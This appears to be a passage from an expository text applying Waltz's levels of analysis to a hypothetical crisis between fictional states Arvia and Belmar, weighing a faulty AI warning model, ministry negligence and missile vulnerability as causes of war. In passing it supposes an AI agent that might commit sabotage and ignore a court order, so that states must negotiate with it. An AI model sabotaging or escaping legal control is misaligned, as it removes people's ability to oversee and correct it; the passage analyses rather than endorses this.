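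Confusing a faulty model with a dangerous situation would also waste effort. If the Corex model misreads silent radars, retraining it might take weeks, while Arvia and Belmar could spend years negotiating over missiles that were not the immediate problem. If both governments would panic at any warning because their missiles are vulnerable, a better model would remove one source of false alarms but leave them just as ready to act on the next alarm. Successful retraining could even do harm if it persuaded them that the danger had passed.

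Placing the cause in the model could also let a careless ministry escape reform. Corex might fix the fault that the inquiry found, but the same officials would then pass on the next model's errors unchecked. An inquiry that blamed only the ministry might leave an identical flaw in Belmar's adviser, beyond the reach of Arvia's reforms. Adding an unnecessary fourth image would do less dramatic harm, by directing attention to a cause that nobody has identified while the known causes could still be remedied.

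### Using several images at once

Waltz distinguishes permissive from immediate causes, so several of these explanations can be true together. The model's false alarm may be the immediate cause of Arvia's alert, the ministry's haste may explain why nobody caught the error, and the fear of losing its missiles may explain why Arvia would fire instead of waiting. In 1988, Waltz wrote that causes within states interact with causes in the structure of the system, so an explanation that leaves out the structure is bound to mislead.

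Suppose three events could lead to war between Arvia and Belmar this year: a false alarm by the model, a gamble by a president and sabotage by the agent. Each has a 10 per cent chance of happening and, because both states fear waiting, a 10 per cent chance of leading to war if it does. The risk of war is therefore 1 per cent from each event and about 3 per cent in total.

A perfect model would remove one route to war and reduce the total to about 2 per cent. Missiles that could survive a first strike might halve the chance that any of the events led to war, which would cut the total to about 1.5 per cent. Both changes together would reduce it to about 1 per cent.

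In this example, reducing the shared fear does more to prevent war than perfecting the model, as Waltz's argument would suggest. But a better model may be available next month, while new submarines or a treaty may take a decade. Governments can reasonably start by improving the model, provided they do not treat that as a complete remedy.

Combining causes in this way does not determine who the parties to the conflict are. Arvia can blame the model, the ministry and the missiles all at once, but it still has to decide whether to negotiate with Belmar alone or with the agent as well. That depends on whether a court order would stop the agent. If it would not, then whatever caused the crisis, Arvia needs to know what the agent would accept and whether it would keep a deal.
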